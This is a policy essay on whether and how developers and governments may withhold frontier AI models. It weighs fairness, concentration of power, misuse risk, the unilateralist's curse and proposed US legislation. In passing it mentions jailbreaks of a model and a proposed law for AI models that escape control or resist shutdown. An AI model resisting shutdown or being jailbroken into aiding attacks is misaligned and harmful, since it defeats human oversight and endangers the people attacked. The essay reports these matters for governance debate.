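Alder and Birch are two invented firms that test hospitals' computer systems for security flaws. Forty hospitals buy this service on two-year contracts, so ten contracts come up for renewal every six months. The firms are equally good and normally win five each. A developer then gives Alder access to a restricted model six months before Birch. With the model, Alder works faster, charges less and wins nine of the ten contracts. Birch gets the model too late to win the four contracts it otherwise would have, and they don't come up again for two years. Each contract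 is worth $50,000 a year, so the six-month delay costs Birch $400,000 in revenue.

Whether this was unfair depends on why the developer put Alder first. If Birch kept its clients' data on poorly protected computers, the developer had a good reason, and Birch could have fixed the problem. If both firms were equally safe but the developer could supervise only one more customer, it could have drawn lots. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a lottery can be fair when people have equal claims to something they cannot share. But if the developer chose Alder because Alder spent more on the developer's other products, Birch has a real grievance. The developer had told everyone it was restricting the model for safety, and then used the restriction to reward a good customer.

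Even then, fairness alone doesn't show that Birch should have had the model. The developer could also have treated the firms equally by excluding both, which would have left more flaws in the hospitals' systems. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Releasing a safer version to everyone solves the problem for some competitors. If one law firm had Fable 5.2 and another had Mythos 5.2, neither would have much to complain about, because the models hardly differ outside the sensitive subjects. Birch would gain much less from the public version, because the safeguards block the work that hospitals pay Birch to do, so it needs a fair chance to qualify for the restricted version.

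### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early argument about power in response to proposals that governments license frontier models. The reasoning of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model can do harm as well as good, and nobody can build one that does only good.
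2. A developer can therefore promise safety only by keeping the model and letting others use it through a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can do much more than people with the service, and can use it to build still better models.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this gap will give a few people more power over everyone else than a society can survive.

Howard concludes that rules meant to make models safe could themselves cause a disaster. He expects people who crave power to steal the full model, bribe insiders, or take jobs in the companies and government departments that control it. He would support open models and regulate risky uses instead.

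Part of Howard's prediction has come true. By June 2026, Anthropic offered the public a restricted service while its staff and selected partners used the same model with fewer safeguards, although no licensing law had required this. Howard was less accurate about the pace of AI progress. He thought society had time, and cited a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That chance now looks far too low, but faster progress makes his worry about power more urgent.

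Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies now decide who may do research at the frontier. He thinks many of their leaders are thoughtful people, but "good intentions are not a governance system". He takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not support unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments pool computing power, models and staff, though he concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets.

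Defenders of withholding can reply that a few companies are easier to watch than millions of users, and that competition limits what any one company can do. OpenAI's release of Astra ended whatever monopoly Anthropic had. But this reply assumes someone outside the companies is watching them and has no stake in the outcome. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can also use access controls to discipline companies that displease them. Moving the decision from Anthropic to the White House would therefore not solve the problem.

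If Anthropic sold its newest model to everyone, customers would still depend on a company that could withdraw the model, weaken it or raise its price, and their payments would help fund the next model. Concern about the company's power gives governments a reason to support rivals, open models or a research commons, but it does not give each individual a right to Anthropic's newest model.

### Judging what nobody can examine

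The public should be able to judge people who hold great power over it. It cannot judge how a company handles a model that no outsider can examine. So the company should let outsiders examine the model, even if it does not sell the model to anyone.

This matters most when the company says it is withholding the model because it is dangerous, since the public otherwise has only the company's word that it is. Customers have a related problem. A hospital that builds on an open-weight model can search it for hidden faults first, as AI Frontiers points out, while a hospital that rents a closed one has to trust the developer's assurances.

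One reply is that a few qualified evaluators can examine a model in depth and publish what they find, much as auditors check a company's accounts for its shareholders. Millions of people with a chat window might still miss a hidden fault. According to the Stimson Center, researchers protested after reading in Anthropic's documentation that Fable 5's answers were being secretly weakened, and the company apologized and made the safeguard visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. Disclosure and public criticism led to that change. People who want accountability can therefore demand independent examination and honest publication, neither of which requires the company to let everybody use the model.

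### One misuser among millions

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls specific information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, sometimes just the knowledge that something is possible. Withholding a model prevents harm from data hazards better than harm from idea hazards. Anthropic showed rival labs that a model like Mythos Preview was possible when it announced what the model could do.

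Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his definitions alone do not justify withholding anything. He gives a stronger reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In any large population, a few people would want to use it, and no punishment would deter them. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city, civilization could not survive, however decent everyone else was. A society therefore cannot safely let everyone have such a technology.

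Suppose a model gave its users that power, and that one user in a million was such a person. If 20,000 people at vetted organizations could use the model, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of them was dangerous. If 100 million people could use it, about 100 of them would be dangerous. Real attackers would try harder than others to get in, but vetting would keep some of them out.

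Modest screening of a mass market would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a catastrophe might need thousands of them or just one. Mill's register of buyers would not help much either, since it works by deterrence and these people may be hard to deter.

One objection is that today's models may not give anyone this power. Bostrom suggests that civilization might well cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but probably not if the same team could make a germ that killed billions. His argument is therefore much stronger for pathogens than for browser flaws, which defenders can repair. It also supports blocking dangerous requests more than withholding a whole model that people mostly use for harmless work.

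Bostrom argues that censorship is at best a stopgap, because other people will rediscover the information. His more general remedy is policing that can stop almost anyone in time to prevent harm. He imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones that sends a constant feed for computers to check. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. He says he has left out nearly all the arguments against such surveillance, and they are formidable.

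Anyone who rejects that remedy has to find another use for the time gained by withholding. The Stimson Center criticizes the Trump administration for restricting models while proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. If a government asks people to go without a model so that defenders can prepare, it should at least fund the preparation.

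### Would wide release arm defenders or attackers?

Howard answers the worry about misuse by pointing out that most people are not malicious. He argues that if everyone had the strongest models, far more people would use them to find and counter threats than to create them. This is a good answer when many defenders can prevent or repair the damage, as they often can with software, but it fails when a single attacker can do irreparable harm before others react.

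Howard and Bostrom agree more about biology than their general views suggest. Howard argues that securing the machines that print DNA would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine. If governments controlled DNA production well, public access to a model that can provide information about pathogens would be less dangerous.

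The form of release also matters. Publishing the weights takes control away from the developer, but it helps attackers, and much of the power would go to firms and governments that can afford to run the model. Selling hosted access with safeguards helps attackers less but leaves the developer in control. No form of release disperses power widely without also helping attackers, so people who favor openness need to say which capabilities they would open and who could defend against their misuse.

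### The least cautious developer

Several labs may each be able to release a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can lead to bad releases even if every lab wants only the common good. Each lab releases a model if it estimates that the release would do more good than harm. Some labs will be too optimistic by chance, and a bad release requires only one such lab.

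In their model, each lab's estimate of the release's value equals the true value plus a random error. If each lab has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* labs makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab then has about a 16% chance of misjudging the release. With four labs, the chance that at least one releases is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

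A lab that understands this should not act on its optimism alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the labs share their evidence, that each demand a higher expected benefit before it acts, or that they follow a majority vote even if they disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among the labs would exclude millions of people the release would affect. An agreement to delay releases could also break antitrust law in the United States.

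The same mathematics applies to vetoes. Suppose a release would do good, with a value of +1, but any one of five officials can block it. The chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58%. The argument therefore counts against letting one person decide for everyone, whether that person wants to release the model or stop it, but it doesn't support caution in general.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember leaks that turned out well better than those that did not, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported the leak.

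Their model also assumes that the labs make independent mistakes and care only about the common good. Real labs read many of the same test results, so they are more likely to all be right or all be wrong. They also earn money from releases, which may make all of them too optimistic. The argument applies most strongly to the first developer to reach a capability, as Anthropic was in April, and much less to developers that follow a rival's release.

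### A developer's freedom to refuse

A gun dealer may turn away a customer who frightens him, even if the law would allow the sale. More generally, people may refuse to supply something when they reasonably believe it would help someone do serious harm. A company that reasonably believes this about its model may therefore withhold it.

A seller's moral freedom to refuse customers is weaker when they have nowhere else to go. The only pharmacist in a remote town has less of this freedom than one of twenty in a city. Anthropic has competitors, so most customers can go elsewhere, but someone who needs a capability that only one company has is closer to the position of the townspeople.

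A developer's freedom to withhold a model is also a stronger defense of keeping it from everyone than of choosing who gets it. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to a model that their competitors could not buy. That access was an advantage, so Anthropic had to justify how it chose them.

Konwinski complains that when Anthropic secretly weakened answers, it assumed such decisions were its own to make. This is a fair criticism of the secrecy, but no law required Anthropic to release or withhold Mythos Preview in April, so releasing the model would also have been the company's decision. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use it as a precedent.

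The freedom belongs to the developer, so a government cannot use it to stop a company that wants to sell. Officials need their own reason, such as danger to others, and must meet the burden of proof that comes with it.

### The best model, an adequate one or a fair choice

A claim-right to the most capable model would oblige its developer to supply everyone, including people it had good reason to fear. Competitors have the strongest reason to want such a right, because the second-best model may not be enough for them. But if the model is dangerous, the developer can treat them fairly by choosing carefully which of them to supply, or by supplying none.

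It is more reasonable to demand access to an adequate model than to a frontier one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. A student can learn to program with a model far behind the frontier. A bookkeeper may need roughly what other bookkeepers use. A hospital that defends its own network needs to find the flaws that attackers can find, so it needs a better model whenever attackers get one.

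Toh and Jain similarly propose narrowing access as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger ones, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the models improve. Only vetted organizations could use frontier models, even for harmless purposes. That is stricter than current practice, since anyone with a $20 Claude subscription can use Fable 5.2. If Fable's safeguards work, shutting out a small firm that only wants help with its accounts would hurt the firm a lot without making anyone much safer.

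The duty to ensure that people have enough access to AI falls more naturally on governments than on AI companies, much as it does with schooling. A government could pay for access or provide computing power, and the human right to science supports such steps. A company that withholds its newest model but sells a good older one leaves most people with enough access.

The argument for choosing users fairly depends less on how capable the model is. A company that says it is withholding a model for safety has committed itself to choosing users for reasons related to safety. If it then accepts one applicant and rejects another who is equally safe and would do as much good, it owes the second an explanation, such as a shortage of chips. A government that approves users owes more, because it has a duty to treat the people under its authority as equals. Birch could demand an explanation without proving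 that it had a right to the model.

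## What rules should bind those who withhold a model?

People who have no right to a model can still ask for more than an explanation from those who withhold it. Think tanks, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed rules for withholding models. They disagree about who should decide, but seven conditions recur in their proposals.

### Seven conditions and the reasons for them

A government needs a legal basis for withholding a model. Without one, officials set the limits of their own power, and a company can't tell whether it is free to refuse. In June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute set out the process.

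With published criteria, a developer can predict before it finishes training whether officials will review its model, and a security firm can see what it must do to qualify for access. De Mooy would add a closed list of possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to choose one and justify it in writing, so they could not leave a company waiting indefinitely.

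Officials should also have evidence that the model adds risk beyond that of existing tools. In June, many security experts thought this evidence was missing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. They asked the administration to reverse its order and to keep any restriction minimal and transparent. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter listed other models that could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese Kimi 2.7. Stamos added that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. By his account, the government had some reason to restrict Mythos 5, which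 Anthropic was already doing, but hardly any to withdraw Fable 5.

The restriction should be the mildest one that works. A filter that blocks requests for attacks still lets lawyers use the model, and an access program lets vetted defenders keep making repairs. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, proposes releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

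A restriction should also expire unless someone justifies it again, because a model adds less risk as rivals catch up. Renewal must take some effort, or officials may extend restrictions by habit, as they seem to do with secrecy orders on patents. De Mooy would let a developer release its model at the end of the review period unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

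Refused applicants also need reasons, because they can't correct a fault without knowing what it is. Officials may have to keep some details secret, but they can usually say whether the problem was the applicant's security, ownership or purpose.

The last condition is independent review. Someone other than the official who made the decision to withhold a model should be able to overturn it, because that official may be slow to admit a mistake or may have had motives unrelated to safety.

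### How a proportionality test combines them

Courts in Canada, Germany and many other countries use a proportionality test to judge restrictions on rights. A restriction passes only if it has an important aim, it helps to achieve that aim, no milder measure would do so about as well, and its benefit is worth the burden.

*R v Oakes* (1986) concerned David Oakes, whom police had found with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. Canadian law presumed that anyone who possessed illegal drugs meant to sell them, unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that fighting the drug trade was an important aim, but struck down the presumption because having a small amount of a drug does not make someone likely to be a dealer.

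Evidence of the added risk from an AI model shows whether withholding it would help and how large the benefit might be. Looking for the mildest effective measure is the third step of the test. A time limit means that someone must repeat all the steps. The other conditions do not affect the weighing, but they let people outside the company or government check it.

Whether a milder measure would work can change quickly. In April Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted with Mythos Preview, so no milder measure would have worked. By 9 June it considered its safeguards good enough to sell Fable 5 to the public. Continuing to withhold the whole model after that would have failed the third step, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

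The final step has no formula, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a small chance of a pandemic outweighs a year of slower drug research. The test does at least require them to state what they compared, and its earlier steps often decide the case.

### Three cases from 2026

The table applies the seven conditions to Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

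| Condition | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | GPT-5.6, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Not needed: Anthropic could keep its own product back | Doubtful: export law may not cover a model's answers | None shown: the government made a request |
| Published criteria | Partly: Anthropic said it was choosing defenders of critical software | No: the government had published no threshold | No: the government had published no threshold |
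| Evidence of added risk | Strong: 181 working Firefox attacks, against two for an earlier model | Weak: a disputed jailbreak, and other models could reportedly find the same flaws | The government published none |
| Mildest effective measure | Yes, until Anthropic had safeguards it trusted | No: the order barred every foreigner from asking about anything | Doubtful: the delay covered the whole model |
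| Time limit | None, but the public got a safer version after two months | None; the order lasted 18 days | None stated; the delay lasted about two weeks |
| Reasons | General reasons, given publicly | Anthropic got mostly verbal evidence; customers got none | OpenAI told customers who had asked for the delay, but not why |
| Independent review | Partly: Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but nobody reviewed who got it | None before the order; Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling | None |

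Anthropic's decision meets the conditions well for a private company, at least for the first two months. The June order does badly on all of them. Its timing was also poor. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. Officials could have objected then, when a delay would have interrupted nobody's work. Sexton notes that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier evaluations.

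The government could also have stated its demands at the start. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that, as conditions of Fable 5's return, Anthropic agreed to search for weaknesses in its own security, involve the government in planning later launches, and report people who used its models maliciously. The Commerce Department also tested a new safety filter. These requirements may be sensible, but if the government had published them in advance, Anthropic could have met them before the launch, and other developers would have known what to expect.

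### What companies owe and what states owe

A company doesn't need a statute to withhold its own product, and it can't be expected to accept a court order to sell a model it reasonably considers dangerous. The requirements of statutory authority and court review are meant for governments, because governments can force people to obey.

The other conditions apply to companies in a weaker form. A company that says it is choosing users for safety can publish its criteria, tell refused applicants which one they failed, and have an employee who was not involved review the decision. Although it cannot promise when its safeguards will be ready, it can promise to reconsider withholding the model by a certain date and publish the result.

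A company also needs less evidence than a government does to withhold a model. It may act on a reasonable belief and be more cautious than necessary, but it has less freedom to be overcautious when it is the only source of a capability that defenders need, as Anthropic was in April.

GPT-5.6 falls between these cases because OpenAI withheld the model at the government's request. The government should have to meet the stricter conditions here. Otherwise, officials could avoid them by making requests instead of giving orders.

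### Who would decide, and how quickly

The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may have to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models. It wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a decision. These protections would apply whichever law the administration relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls instead.

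Sexton wants a safety review before every frontier release, and would bar any model that fails from the market. CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing center) or government-licensed private verifiers could run the review. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he is open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to *AI #179 Part 2*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter.

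Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that the government set minimum safety standards and send examiners into the companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* treats emergency orders as a last resort. Each developer's safety plan would already state the conditions under which the developer must stop, so the company and the government would have less to argue about in a crisis. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

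Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, would regulate the labs rather than individual models. In his Foundation for American Innovation essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for government approval. In the full text, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposes that licensed private auditors check whether labs follow their own safety plans. He argues that labs produce too many models for officials to approve each one, and that some of the danger comes from models they use only internally. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which has supported the general idea.

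Two bills in the House of Representatives would create emergency powers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mainly concerns models that escape human control. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown or doing something unintended that killed at least ten people. A jailbreak that had harmed nobody would probably not qualify. The company would have to tell users about the order where possible, a rare protection for customers, but the order would have no expiry date.

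The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who must alert the secretary within 72 hours if they find such a risk. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before a release whether the model should go out.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | How fast, and for how long | Appeal |
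|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch, under a new law | Left to Congress | Temporary; no period given | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Sexton, for Third Way | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Whether the model is safe to release | Before release; decisions expire, but no period given | Not specified |
| ARI | Named senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | At once; lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Ordinary appeals from the court's ruling |
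| Ball's essay | Licensed private auditors | Whether a lab follows its own safety plan | Continuous audits; no wait before each release | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred, and the response is proportionate | As soon as practicable; no expiry | Petition within 48 hours; after five days, silence counts as refusal; then a federal appeals court |
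| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once; 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; courts review final orders |

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft also relied on licensed verifiers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden some state AI laws for three years; the corresponding section of FRONTIER has no end date. A critic writing in *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that FRONTIER also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. This weakens independent review, because employees may be the only people who know that a company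 has exaggerated or hidden a danger.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, and two weeks later Lieu urged Congress to pass it this year. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

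### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

If FRONTIER had been law on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would still have made the decision. But he would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws would hardly support that finding.

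Lutnick would normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing his order. The order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it, and he would have had to lift any part not needed to prevent the risk. A ban on questions about copyright law could not have lasted long under that rule. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing, Lutnick would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

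The bill is less clear about marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so Anthropic could not have used that exclusion by pointing to it. But Anthropic could have relied on another clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". Congress could clarify this by stating whether officials must compare a model with its competitors.

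The larger weakness is the delay before a court can step in. Lutnick lifted the actual controls after 18 days, but a provisional order under FRONTIER can last 45. No court could review such an order until the secretary had made it final, except on a claim that the law or his authority under it was unconstitutional. Had FRONTIER applied in June, a customer like Legion could not have challenged the evidence behind the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days, and Lutnick would have had to publish his reasons for lifting the order, but not the order itself. ARI's 72-hour limit is much better suited to models that stay at the frontier for only a few months.

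### Would published thresholds help attackers?

One objection to published criteria is that they reveal which capabilities the government fears and how it tests for them. An attacker could learn what to look for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the limit.

De Mooy replies that the government can publish the threshold and keep the test secret, as it did with encryption. It could announce that it reviews any model able to attack well-protected systems without human help, but keep secret which systems it uses in the test. Attackers would learn little from this announcement, since AI companies already advertise what their models can do.

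Developers could still exploit a simple threshold. FRONTIER covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure a company can calculate in advance. But training methods keep improving, so a model below the line may soon match today's best. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to decide which models to examine, and rely on tests of dangerous capabilities for the decision itself.

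Secret tests also make a decision harder to challenge, because a developer may not be allowed to see the question its model got wrong. Judges can, however, read classified evidence in private. De Mooy suggests that officials who fail to report on their reviews should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

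### Would review be too slow?

Sexton, who favors mandatory review, admits that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while AI companies release new models every few months. Ball adds that a lab recovers much of a model's training cost in the first months after release, before competitors catch up. He also thinks delaying release can make models less safe, because developers improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use the models.

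A deadline answers part of this objection, especially if the developer may release the model when time runs out. But then an overworked office could let a dangerous model through by failing to finish its review. That risk is acceptable for many hosted models, which the developer can withdraw later, but much harder to accept for open weights or for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

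Deadlines therefore depend on having enough reviewers. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has approved a separate bill to write CAISI into law. FRONTIER would assign much of the work to a new under secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the act for doing little to set up the office.

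### Could a president use the power against opponents?

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that an administration able to block a model can demand concessions unrelated to safety. He cites China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. Regulators later withheld approval from AI services until satisfied that their models fitted "core socialist values". An American official might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

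Control over early access could be abused too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats.

Ball's private auditors would make the White House less directly involved with the labs, but Sexton points out that auditors paid by the labs might approve whatever their clients wanted. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from one developer. Courts would still be needed, because under most of these plans a government official makes the binding decision.

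In May, Loesel proposed avoiding the danger by keeping government testing voluntary. The Commerce Department later withdrew Fable 5 without any law written for the purpose, which made it harder to argue that a president has no power to abuse without a licensing law. FRONTIER would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the limit did not apply to them.
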